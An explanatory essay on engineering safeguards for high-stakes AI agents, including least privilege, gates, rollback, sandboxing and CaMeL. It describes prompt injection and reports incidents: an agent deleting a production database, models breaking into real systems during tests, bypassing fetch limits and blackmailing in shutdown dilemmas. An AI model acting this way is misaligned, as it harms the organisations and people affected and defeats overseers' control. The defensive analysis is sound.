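# Compartmentalisation, defence in depth, rollback and graceful failure in high-consequence AI systems

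## What these systems are and which engineering principles apply to them

A high-consequence AI-mediated system is one in which an AI model's output leads to payments, changes to infrastructure or official decisions that can do serious harm. Many newer ones use an agent, an AI model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Engineers in other fields have long had to build safe systems from parts that sometimes fail, and several of their methods apply here. Compartmentalisation divides a system so that a failure or compromise in one part cannot reach the others. Defence in depth uses several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state. Graceful failure means failing in a way that keeps people safe and essential services running.

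*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Some organisations evidently already use agents beyond these limits, and the engineering methods matter most for those systems.

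### The parts of the system

Take an imaginary benefits agency that pays housing support. Its agent checks claims against income records and issues payments, typically of £200.

A claimant uploads a form and a letter from her landlord. The harness is the ordinary software around a model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and holds its credentials. It joins the agency's standing instructions, the form and the letter into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies, also in text, with a request to look up the claimant's income, in a format the harness can parse. The harness runs the look-up, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. After a few rounds, the model replies with a request to pay £200 into a certain bank account. The harness forwards that request to the payment system with the agent's credential, a secret key or token that identifies the caller. The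 payment system checks the credential and sends the money. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in general this way, as models that repeatedly call tools in a loop.

The model only outputs text, and the harness acts on that text to move the money, so a check can be placed between the two steps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "action boundary" for the interfaces through which an agent reaches protected resources, such as files, commands and network connections. The check, called a gate, belongs at that boundary and allows, blocks or escalates a proposed action before it runs.

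The system on the far side of the boundary existed before the agent did. The benefits agency has a payment ledger, an immigration office has a case system that sends out decisions, and an electricity company has operational technology, meaning the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and transport. This existing system largely determines what kind of harm can occur and how much of it anyone can undo. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but nobody can undo an hour without power at a hospital.

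Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the software that calls the model, handles its tool calls and ends the loop, and "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* also counts the configuration as part of the harness. This section uses that broader sense because a fault in either the software or the configuration can let a bad payment through. The university's report also argues that the model and harness should be evaluated together. A strong model can do badly on long tasks without scoped permissions and a way to recover from errors, while a weaker one can be more dependable inside a harness that restricts destructive actions. For the benefits agency, testing the model's accuracy on sample claims therefore doesn't show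 how many of its errors would reach the bank.

### Malfunction, misuse and attack

In a malfunction, nobody intends harm. The benefits agent might read a monthly wage as a weekly one and refuse a valid claim. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a real case that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

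Misuse starts with someone who has legitimate access. In the six agencies' example, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. A caseworker at the benefits agency could likewise ask its agent to approve a cousin's claim.

An attack comes from outside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks more coarsely, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The distinction between misuse and attack is still useful to an engineer, because an agency can restrict what its own staff may ask for but cannot stop the public from sending it letters.

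The cause of a failure also affects how often it happens. A malfunction recurs only when an ordinary claim triggers it, whereas an attacker who finds a wording that works can submit it repeatedly. The cause matters less at the action boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets the same requirements there whether a forbidden action results from manipulation, model error or misaligned objectives.

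The characteristic attack on agents is prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment system that instructs a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A dishonest claimant could likewise hide an instruction in white lettering in a landlord's letter.

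The title compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which makes the database engine treat whatever the visitor typed as data and never execute it. A language model has no equivalent. It predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far, and the agency's instructions and the landlord's letter are parts of one sequence. Developers can mark which passages are data, train the model to give priority to instructions, or try to detect injected text. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

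Christodorescu and colleagues point out a further difficulty, which is that agents need to take some direction from what they read. Tool documentation, for example, is meant to change an agent's behaviour. An agent asked to summarise one software issue may also find that the issue depends on another, and sensibly summarise both. On their account, this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how much it changes. The benefits agent should respond to a sentence in the letter saying that the rent rose in April, but not to one saying that the claim is approved, even though both come in the same letter from the same sender.

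David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Designers would then plan for the damage an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The benefits agency would consider what someone writing a landlord's letter could do with the agent's payment credential.

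### The principles of 1975 and their gaps

The standard answers to that question come from time-sharing computers, which many people used at once. *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that Jerome Saltzer published five design principles in 1974, drawn from one such system, Multics. Saltzer and Schroeder expanded the list to eight in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They offered principles because no one knew how to build a system without flaws, so designers needed ways to make flaws fewer and less serious. Four of the eight apply directly to agents, as does a further principle that Saltzer and Schroeder were less sure of.

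**Least privilege** gives each component only the access that its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly for limiting the damage from an accident or error. The benefits agent's credential might allow only payments on housing claims up to a fixed amount, so the agent could not change bank details or open the files of people who have not claimed. This reduces the blast radius, which is everything that one failing component can damage. The six agencies sketch the opposite case, a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits all of that access, and alters contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert.

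**Complete mediation** requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and their concern still applies. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on stored permissions, and an attacker who controls one of its components uses them to reach account functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The benefits agency's payment system should check each payment separately, instead of checking the agent once when it logs in. This is easy if the agent calls a payment function with a named payee and amount. It is much harder if the agent clicks through web pages, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a rule about clicks and keystrokes does little to control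 their effects.

**Separation of privilege** requires two separately held keys to open one lock, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with seeing in 1973 that the principle applied to computers. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. At the benefits agency, the agent could prepare large payments and a caseworker with a separate credential could release them. A second copy of the same model would make a weak second key, because a letter that deceives one copy may well deceive the other.

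**Fail-safe defaults** mean that access is denied unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder trace the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. It makes mistakes easier to discover, because an error in a list of permissions blocks something legitimate and somebody soon complains, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. A benefits agency should therefore pay only into accounts it has verified, rather than into any account missing from a list of known frauds. Saltzer and Schroeder call refusal "a safe situation", but it is not safe for a tenant with rent due on Friday. An agency that adopts the principle also needs a quick route to a human decision, or it will move the harm from the treasury to the claimant.

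**Compromise recording** means reliably recording that a breach has happened, sometimes in place of a more elaborate mechanism to prevent it. Their example is a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which won't keep a thief out but ensures that the next legitimate user sees the damage. They say the principle applies "only imperfectly" to computers, because a clever intruder can repair the damage and alter the record of it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes it a main component, with a tamper-evident record of every decision. An agent that can write to its own log can still alter the record, so the six agencies advise isolating agents from write access to logs. Even an intact log can mislead, as in the procurement scenario, where the attacker's payments look legitimate because they carry the trusted agent's name.

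These principles govern who may do what. The benefits agent is permitted to pay people, so its payments pass every access check even when it misreads a payslip and pays the wrong amount. Tallam adds that a series of permitted steps can have a combined effect that nobody authorised. This is presumably why newer lists of principles cover more than access control. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists defence in depth alongside least privilege and complete mediation. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names ten principles for agents, including validated deployment and interruptibility.

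The methods for dealing with permitted but wrong actions have other origins. Staged release came from operators of large web services, who gave a new version a small share of real work before the rest, which they called canary release. Rollback came from the database systems of the 1970s, which kept a log of changes to undo transactions that had stopped halfway. Sagas later extended the idea to chains of transactions. Graceful failure has roots in railway signalling, where a broken wire sets the signal to danger, and in fault-tolerant computers that kept running at reduced capacity when a part broke. The six agencies now recommend all three methods for agents.

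### Counting the loss

A simple formula helps to keep the mechanisms apart. It is a bookkeeping device, not a result from the literature:

yearly loss = λ × r × t × c × (1 − u)

| Factor | Meaning | Mechanisms that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| λ | harmful episodes a year | layered gates, change control, testing before release |
| r | harmful actions an hour | rate limits, canary release |
| t | hours until someone detects and stops the episode | monitoring, audit records, stop controls |
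| c | loss per action | compartmentalisation, least privilege, limits on amounts |
| u | share of the loss that the operator undoes | rollback, holds on payments, refunds and other offsetting actions |

Canary release, for example, reduces a factor by limiting how many claims a new version handles. A faulty version that would make 500 wrong payments an hour across all claims makes about 25 an hour while it handles only 5% of them. Graceful failure has no row of its own, but it reduces t. Staff will hesitate to stop the agent if they know that doing so will stop every tenant's rent money, and a workable manual procedure lets them stop it sooner.

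Suppose the benefits agency suffers two harmful episodes a year. In each, the agent makes 500 wrong payments an hour for four hours, at £200 each, and the agency recovers half the money. The yearly loss is 2 × 500 × 4 × £200 × 0.5 = £400,000. Now suppose that better monitoring lets the agency stop each episode after half an hour, and that a short hold on outgoing payments raises the recovered share to 0.8. The loss becomes 2 × 500 × 0.5 × £200 × 0.2 = £20,000. Stopping sooner cuts the loss by a factor of 8 and recovering more cuts it by a further factor of 2.5, so the loss falls twentyfold without any change in the model or its error rate.

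The figures leave out anything that has no price. A tenant's wrongly refused claim might enter the formula as £200 with u equal to 1, because the agency later pays the arrears in full, even if she has lost her home in the meantime.

The formula also uses averages, which can hide the worst case. Suppose nineteen episodes in twenty last one hour, while the twentieth begins at eight on a Friday evening and runs until staff return at nine on Monday, 61 hours later. The average is still four hours and the yearly loss still £400,000, but the agency pays out £6.1 million in the long episode alone. At two episodes a year, it should expect one like this about every ten years. It will probably recover less than half of that money, since the recipients have had a weekend to move it. This means t and u are not independent, and multiplying their averages understates the loss.

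A hard limit deals with this case. If the payment system refuses all further payments from the agent once a running total reaches £500,000, and only a member of staff can reset the total, then an episode costs at most £500,000 before someone has to look, even if it starts on a Friday night. The payment system has to enforce the limit itself, so that nothing in the model's output can raise it, and the limit has to be high enough to let an ordinary day's claims through.

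## Why a well-behaved model is not enough

A payment limit takes work to build and will sometimes hold up a legitimate claim. The argument for building one anyway is that a system is fragile if the model's good behaviour is its only safeguard. Even though the developer trained the benefits agency's model carefully and it did well on last year's claims, high volume, hostile inputs and differences between testing and use each give a reason to expect an occasional bad action. If the system also gives one component control of everything, that action can do serious damage.

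### The argument and its premises

Suppose the agent makes a harmful error once in every 100,000 actions and takes a million actions a year. The agency should expect ten such errors a year (np, for n actions with error rate p). If the errors are independent, the chance of a year without any is (1 − p)^n, or about 1 in 22,000. Ten errors a year are a serious problem if a single one can do major harm before anyone corrects it, as deleting a database could. Ten wrong payments of £200 would only be a nuisance.

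The error rate is also hard to know in advance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A search of about 481 million transcripts, the records of model runs, found no others as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access. Three of the four cases came from a set of roughly 141,000 runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet during a cyber test, a rate of one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations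 in nine of 43 runs. The incidents differ in model and severity, and the testers had switched off the usual cyber safeguards in all of them. Still, an agency would be unwise to assume that a rate from one setting holds where the model has more opportunity to do harm.

An average rate is even less useful against attackers, because they choose their inputs. If a hidden instruction works once in 100 attempts, someone who sends 300 letters has a 95% chance of at least one success. This assumes that outsiders can put text in front of the model, that attempts are easy to repeat, and that nobody reacts to the failed ones. An agent that reads landlords' letters is exposed to this problem, while one that reads only its own organisation's meter readings may not be.

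Testing justifies trust only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised them as tests, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Asking a model or reading its output may not reveal that it has recognised a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the internal activity represented the situation as a test but the written output did not mention it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) expects written reasoning to become a poorer guide to a model's thinking, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models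 at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Models can also mistake real conditions for a test. In the four break-ins, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. None of this proves that models generally behave worse in use than in tests, but it does make a good test score weaker evidence than it appears.

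A bad action does little damage if something outside the model blocks it. The argument therefore holds only if the model's credentials give it access well beyond its task and no independent check blocks its actions. Both were true at a small software company in April 2026.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on, in about nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and a company called Railway hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab. Both companies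 had reputations to protect, but they agree on most of what happened.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. A fail-safe default would have made the agent stop at the mismatch and call a person.

The agent needed a token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. The first missing barrier was therefore compartmentalisation, because an agent working on staging could read a credential that worked on live systems.

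Crane and Abdelwahab disagree mainly about what the token could do. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete production volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that this token had access to the whole account, but that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or to a single project and environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens made the broadest choice the easy one. The accounts are compatible if Crane is describing the token's purpose and Abdelwahab its scope. Either way, the token violated the principle of least privilege. Railway's narrower tokens might not have been narrow enough either, because none of those Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation. A token for managing the production site's domains could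 presumably still have deleted its data.

The agent then sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give it instructions. The API checked the token and deleted the volume immediately. Separation of privilege would have required a second approval from someone else. The API also provided no rollback, whereas a person who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, a limit the system itself should have enforced.

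The backups PocketOS relied on were in the same volume, so the deletion removed access to them too. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The latest other copy Crane could restore was three months old. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the old API route had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) notes that both companies confirm the recovery.

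For more than 30 hours, however, Railway could not say whether recovery was possible. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Graceful failure would have needed a fallback mode, a simpler way of running while the main system was down. Even a nightly list of the next few days' bookings, stored elsewhere, would have helped.

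The PocketOS agent's written instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. After the deletion, the founder asked the agent why it had done this, and it listed the rules it had broken. This list, which his title calls a confession, is poor evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain itself can generate a plausible account whether or not that account matches what produced the action. The rule it quoted is more informative. It names commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Deleting a storage volume through a web API is outside the rule's wording but plainly within its purpose, so the rule could prevent the deletion only if the model applied it beyond its wording. Railway now delays every deletion through the API by 48 hours, whoever or whatever requests it, so this safeguard does not depend on how a model interprets a rule.

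### How far good behaviour carries over

A better-trained model might have stopped at the mismatched credential. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined how far such training generalises. In one of the fictional dilemmas used in earlier tests, an agent faced shutdown and could blackmail the engineer responsible, and Claude 4 models sometimes did so. The researchers attribute this mainly to the fact that nearly all the relevant safety training had used chat conversations without tools, and good behaviour in chat did not fully carry over to agents.

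Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. About 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations cut the rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of these cut it to about 1%. A set one twenty-eighth the size of that larger one, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, did just as well.

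For an operator, the results outside these dilemmas matter most. Training on close copies of the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while training on the advice examples improved both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. This training is a second possible explanation for Sonnet 4.5's clean scores, besides its recognising the tests, and under either explanation the scores overstate how well it would behave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues say that even Opus 4.5's 0% does not guarantee safety in all situations.

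Seven months later, Lindsey still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In further Anthropic case studies set in simulated workplaces, some agents altered records and hid a code change, despite progress on the original blackmail tests.

Good behaviour can also weaken when several agents work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. Both were asked to build a program that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. In the test set of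 100 patient records, catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. The pattern reversed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator could not have predicted either result from the single agent's behaviour.

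Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent attends to its own part and none takes charge of the whole. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice patients at risk, and to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours from the transcripts and knew how each run had turned out, so its labels may be biased. The explanation was also weaker for the news task.

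Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system. The coding agents were staying within their assigned tasks, as a designer who values compartmentalisation would want, but that alone did not make the system safe. The lead could do its job because it had permission to change any file. A divided system still needs a person or agent with a view of the whole and the authority to act on it.

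### The Five Eyes guidance

The month after the PocketOS deletion, the six cyber security agencies, all from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published their guidance on agents. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its closing advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The advice applies until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

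The restriction to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks comes with a second rule: never give an agent broad or unrestricted access. PocketOS shows why both are necessary. Its agent was doing a routine task in staging, which many organisations would have classed as low-risk, but it had access to production. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want mechanisms that prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier activities by itself, and that make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. They give deleting critical records as an example of an action that needs human approval because an error would have serious consequences.

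The agencies also recommend that organisations widen an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and withdraw them after failures. They suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or abolishing the task may carry less risk. Their reasoning requires only that nobody can yet reliably measure how often agents misbehave.

### Objections

Models and the methods for training them are improving fast. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of the training process and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that first training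 a model on documents about how it should behave changes how its later alignment training generalises, and they used this to substantially reduce misconduct by agents. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is deeply worried about future ones. If progress continues, outside restrictions might eventually cause more trouble than they prevent.

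Better training weakens the argument from volume, but an error rate a hundred times lower yields just as many errors if agents take a hundred times as many actions. Chen and colleagues also worked on failures that public benchmarks can already measure, and in the sepsis task the more capable models had larger gaps. Operators can expect fewer incidents per action from better models, but they have no established way to tell when the rate is low enough to do without other safeguards.

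Restrictions also make agents less useful, which can itself cause harm. If every payment waits for a caseworker, some tenants will get their rent money late. Railway's API used to act immediately partly because its customers' automated release scripts depended on that. A rule confining agents to low-risk tasks may also exclude the work where they could do the most good. I think this objection defeats any claim that more restriction is always safer, but it is much weaker against controls that make an action reversible. Under Railway's new rule, an agent can still delete a volume, and only the final erasure has to wait.

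Human operators also make mistakes. People left the PocketOS token in a readable file, and people built an API that deleted live data without a second check. A fair comparison for the agent is a tired engineer with the same access, and we can't tell from either company's account which of them deletes more databases. That uncertainty is hardly a reason to remove the limits, because engineers developed most of them to contain human mistakes. Agents also add the risk that a hundred copies of one model may all misread the same kind of payslip, whereas a hundred caseworkers will misread different ones.

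The remaining objection, that external limits cannot supply good judgement, is correct. A cap of £500,000 stops a runaway series of payments but does not distinguish valid claims from invalid ones, so the model's good behaviour is still necessary. The fragility argument is only that good behaviour is not sufficient. That argument is strongest where a single action can do serious harm that nobody can quickly undo. For an agent that drafts letters for a caseworker to check, good behaviour plus the caseworker may be enough.

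### What alignment and engineering each cover

Anthropic's break-ins involved both kinds of failure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Working containment would have kept even a reckless model off the real internet, and a more careful model might have done no harm once connected. The UK institute's test deliberately allowed internet access, so much more depended on the model's judgement.

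Alignment cannot prevent some failures. If a thief copies the benefits agent's credential and calls the payment system directly, the model never runs, so its alignment makes no difference. Only the payment system can refuse the request. Engineering controls, in turn, do not stop a cruel or foolish decision that falls within the agent's permissions.

The model's behaviour also affects how well the limits hold. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around restrictions in its tool for fetching web pages. Those cases had little real-world impact, but a model that looks for ways around a limit will find gaps that a more compliant one would leave alone. The limits can also help training, because each blocked attempt gives developers a real example of misbehaviour that their tests may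 have missed.

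## Compartmentalisation: limiting what one failure can reach

In the simplest design, the benefits agency's agent holds one credential that can read every claim and pay any account. If the agency has 50,000 open claims and a payment round worth £10 million, an attacker whose letter deceives the agent could reach all of those records and payments. Compartmentalisation divides the work among components that each hold a small part of the access, to try to limit the attacker to a single claim.

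### Separate credentials for reading, proposing and paying

The agency could split its agent into a reader, a proposer and a payer. The reader is a model that opens the documents for one claim and returns a few values, such as the monthly rent. The proposer is a model that combines those values with the claimant's income record and adds a proposed payment to a queue. The payer is ordinary software, with no model, that takes proposals from the queue and instructs the bank.

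The reader's credential opens one claim's documents and nothing else. The proposer's credential lets the proposer read the extracted values and the income record, and add one proposal for that claim. Only the payer's credential works at the bank. The payer looks up the account number in the agency's register of verified accounts, so no letter can change where the money goes.

The tokens for reading and proposing expire after ten minutes. A small program issues them when a claim arrives, and the models cannot request them. If the reader could request a token for any claim number, it would no longer be limited to one claim. A stolen token gives access to one claim for at most ten minutes, whereas the token that the PocketOS agent found covered a whole account. Anthropic has similarly cut the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data.

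The payer also needs to be able to verify who sent a request. According to *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an agent's identity in most agent software is just a name it declares for itself. In the paper's example, one agent in a team asks another to review some code, and the reviewer cannot tell who authorised the request. A payer that trusted any message headed "from the proposer" would also pay out when anything else on the agency's network used that heading. The paper proposes cryptographic credentials that record who built an agent, what code it runs and who approved its use.

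A request with a genuine credential can still be wrong. A deceived reader can report a rent of £1,400 instead of £700, and the proposer will pass on the result under its own valid identity. This boundary confines the loss to that claim but cannot prevent it.

### Why the boundary belongs outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats any program it runs. The gate, which the paper calls a reference monitor, compares every request with a written policy. If the agency instead kept one broad credential and told the model to touch only the current claim, it would rely on the component most likely to fail to enforce the limit.

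A model can also do the checking, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if such a check is right 99% of the time, attackers will look for the other 1%. Attackers can also combine an input that deceives the agent with one that deceives the model checking it. Another advantage of fixed rules is that when engineers remove an action from the permitted list, the monitor still refuses everything it refused before. Retraining a model gives no such guarantee, because it may improve one behaviour and worsen another.

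The monitor has to see every request and withstand attack by the agent itself. Zou and colleagues criticise current products on this point. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, runs its policy engine in the same process as the agents it governs, so anything that took over the process could presumably take over the checks too. Even a perfect monitor will enforce a bad policy, so if the agency's rules let the proposer open any claim, the monitor will allow it.

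### Isolated execution and network allowlists

The reader opens files from strangers, so the agency runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. If a malicious document takes control of the reader's software, the sandbox blocks access to other claims and to the payer's key.

A sandbox controls access to files, devices and connections, but it doesn't check the meaning of the data that passes through them. Zou and colleagues note that a hidden instruction in a tool's reply is well-formed data, so it breaks no rule that an operating system enforces. An agent also breaks no such rule when it puts false figures in a file it is allowed to write to.

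A network allowlist permits connections only to named destinations. The reader needs to reach the model's API and the agency's document store, so the agency blocks everything else. This stops a hijacked reader from sending claimants' records straight to an outsider's server, but each permitted destination could also be used to leak data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) observes that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can make an agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case in the coding tool Claude Code. The tool asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran one common diagnostic command without asking, and that was enough to leak secrets.

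Services on an agent's allowlist may have wider access than the agent itself. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes with restricted network access and some model safeguards turned off. The agents could all reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests on their behalf. Its shared storage also let supposedly separate runs communicate. The agents went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them. An allowlist therefore has to account for everything each permitted service can reach.

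### Test environments that were online

Separating test systems from production lets people make mistakes without harming anyone. The benefits agency's test copy contains invented claims, and no credential in it works at the real bank. At PocketOS, a stray live credential broke that separation. In the cases Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, the separation failed in the network.

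OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, and Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. The exercises required the models to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Neither company knew about the connection.

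Models entered the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, 15 outside computers ran malicious code that a model had published. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations, neither had noticed anything.

The first review also missed some runs. While gathering records in August for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found more tests that had been online, including one from January that involved a fourth break-in. At least one supposedly sealed environment had been open six months before anyone checked.

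In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that view in September, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its closer analysis found that the models had played down evidence that the targets were real. The revision changes little for compartmentalisation, because Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Newer models still need isolation. In a simulated copy of one of the exercises, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%.

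The environment was supposed to be isolated, but nobody had verified that it was. Trying to load an outside web page from inside it would probably have exposed the problem in seconds. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its protection had depended mostly on one safeguard, a correctly configured environment. It now asks testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, keep API keys outside the sandbox, and have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision and with no internet connection. Partners should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for a solution outside the exercise.

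Anthropic has also changed the wording of its prompts, which should now tell the model not to use the internet rather than that it has no internet access. The instruction still applies if the isolation fails, but a claim that there is no access would then be false, just when the model most needs accurate information.

The benefits agency can adopt the main precaution with little effort. Before each test, a script inside the test copy tries to connect to the bank and the live claims database, and the test does not start if either responds.

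### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

Sandboxes and allowlists do not stop a model from treating a sentence in a letter as an instruction. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced a design for this problem called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). Its central idea is to decide what the agent will do before any untrusted text can influence the decision.

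As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and never sees the documents. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a housing claim, the plan might be:

```
letter = read_letter(claim)
rent   = extract(letter, "monthly rent", number)
income = look_up_income(claim)
amount = entitlement(rent, income)
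propose_payment(claim, amount)
```

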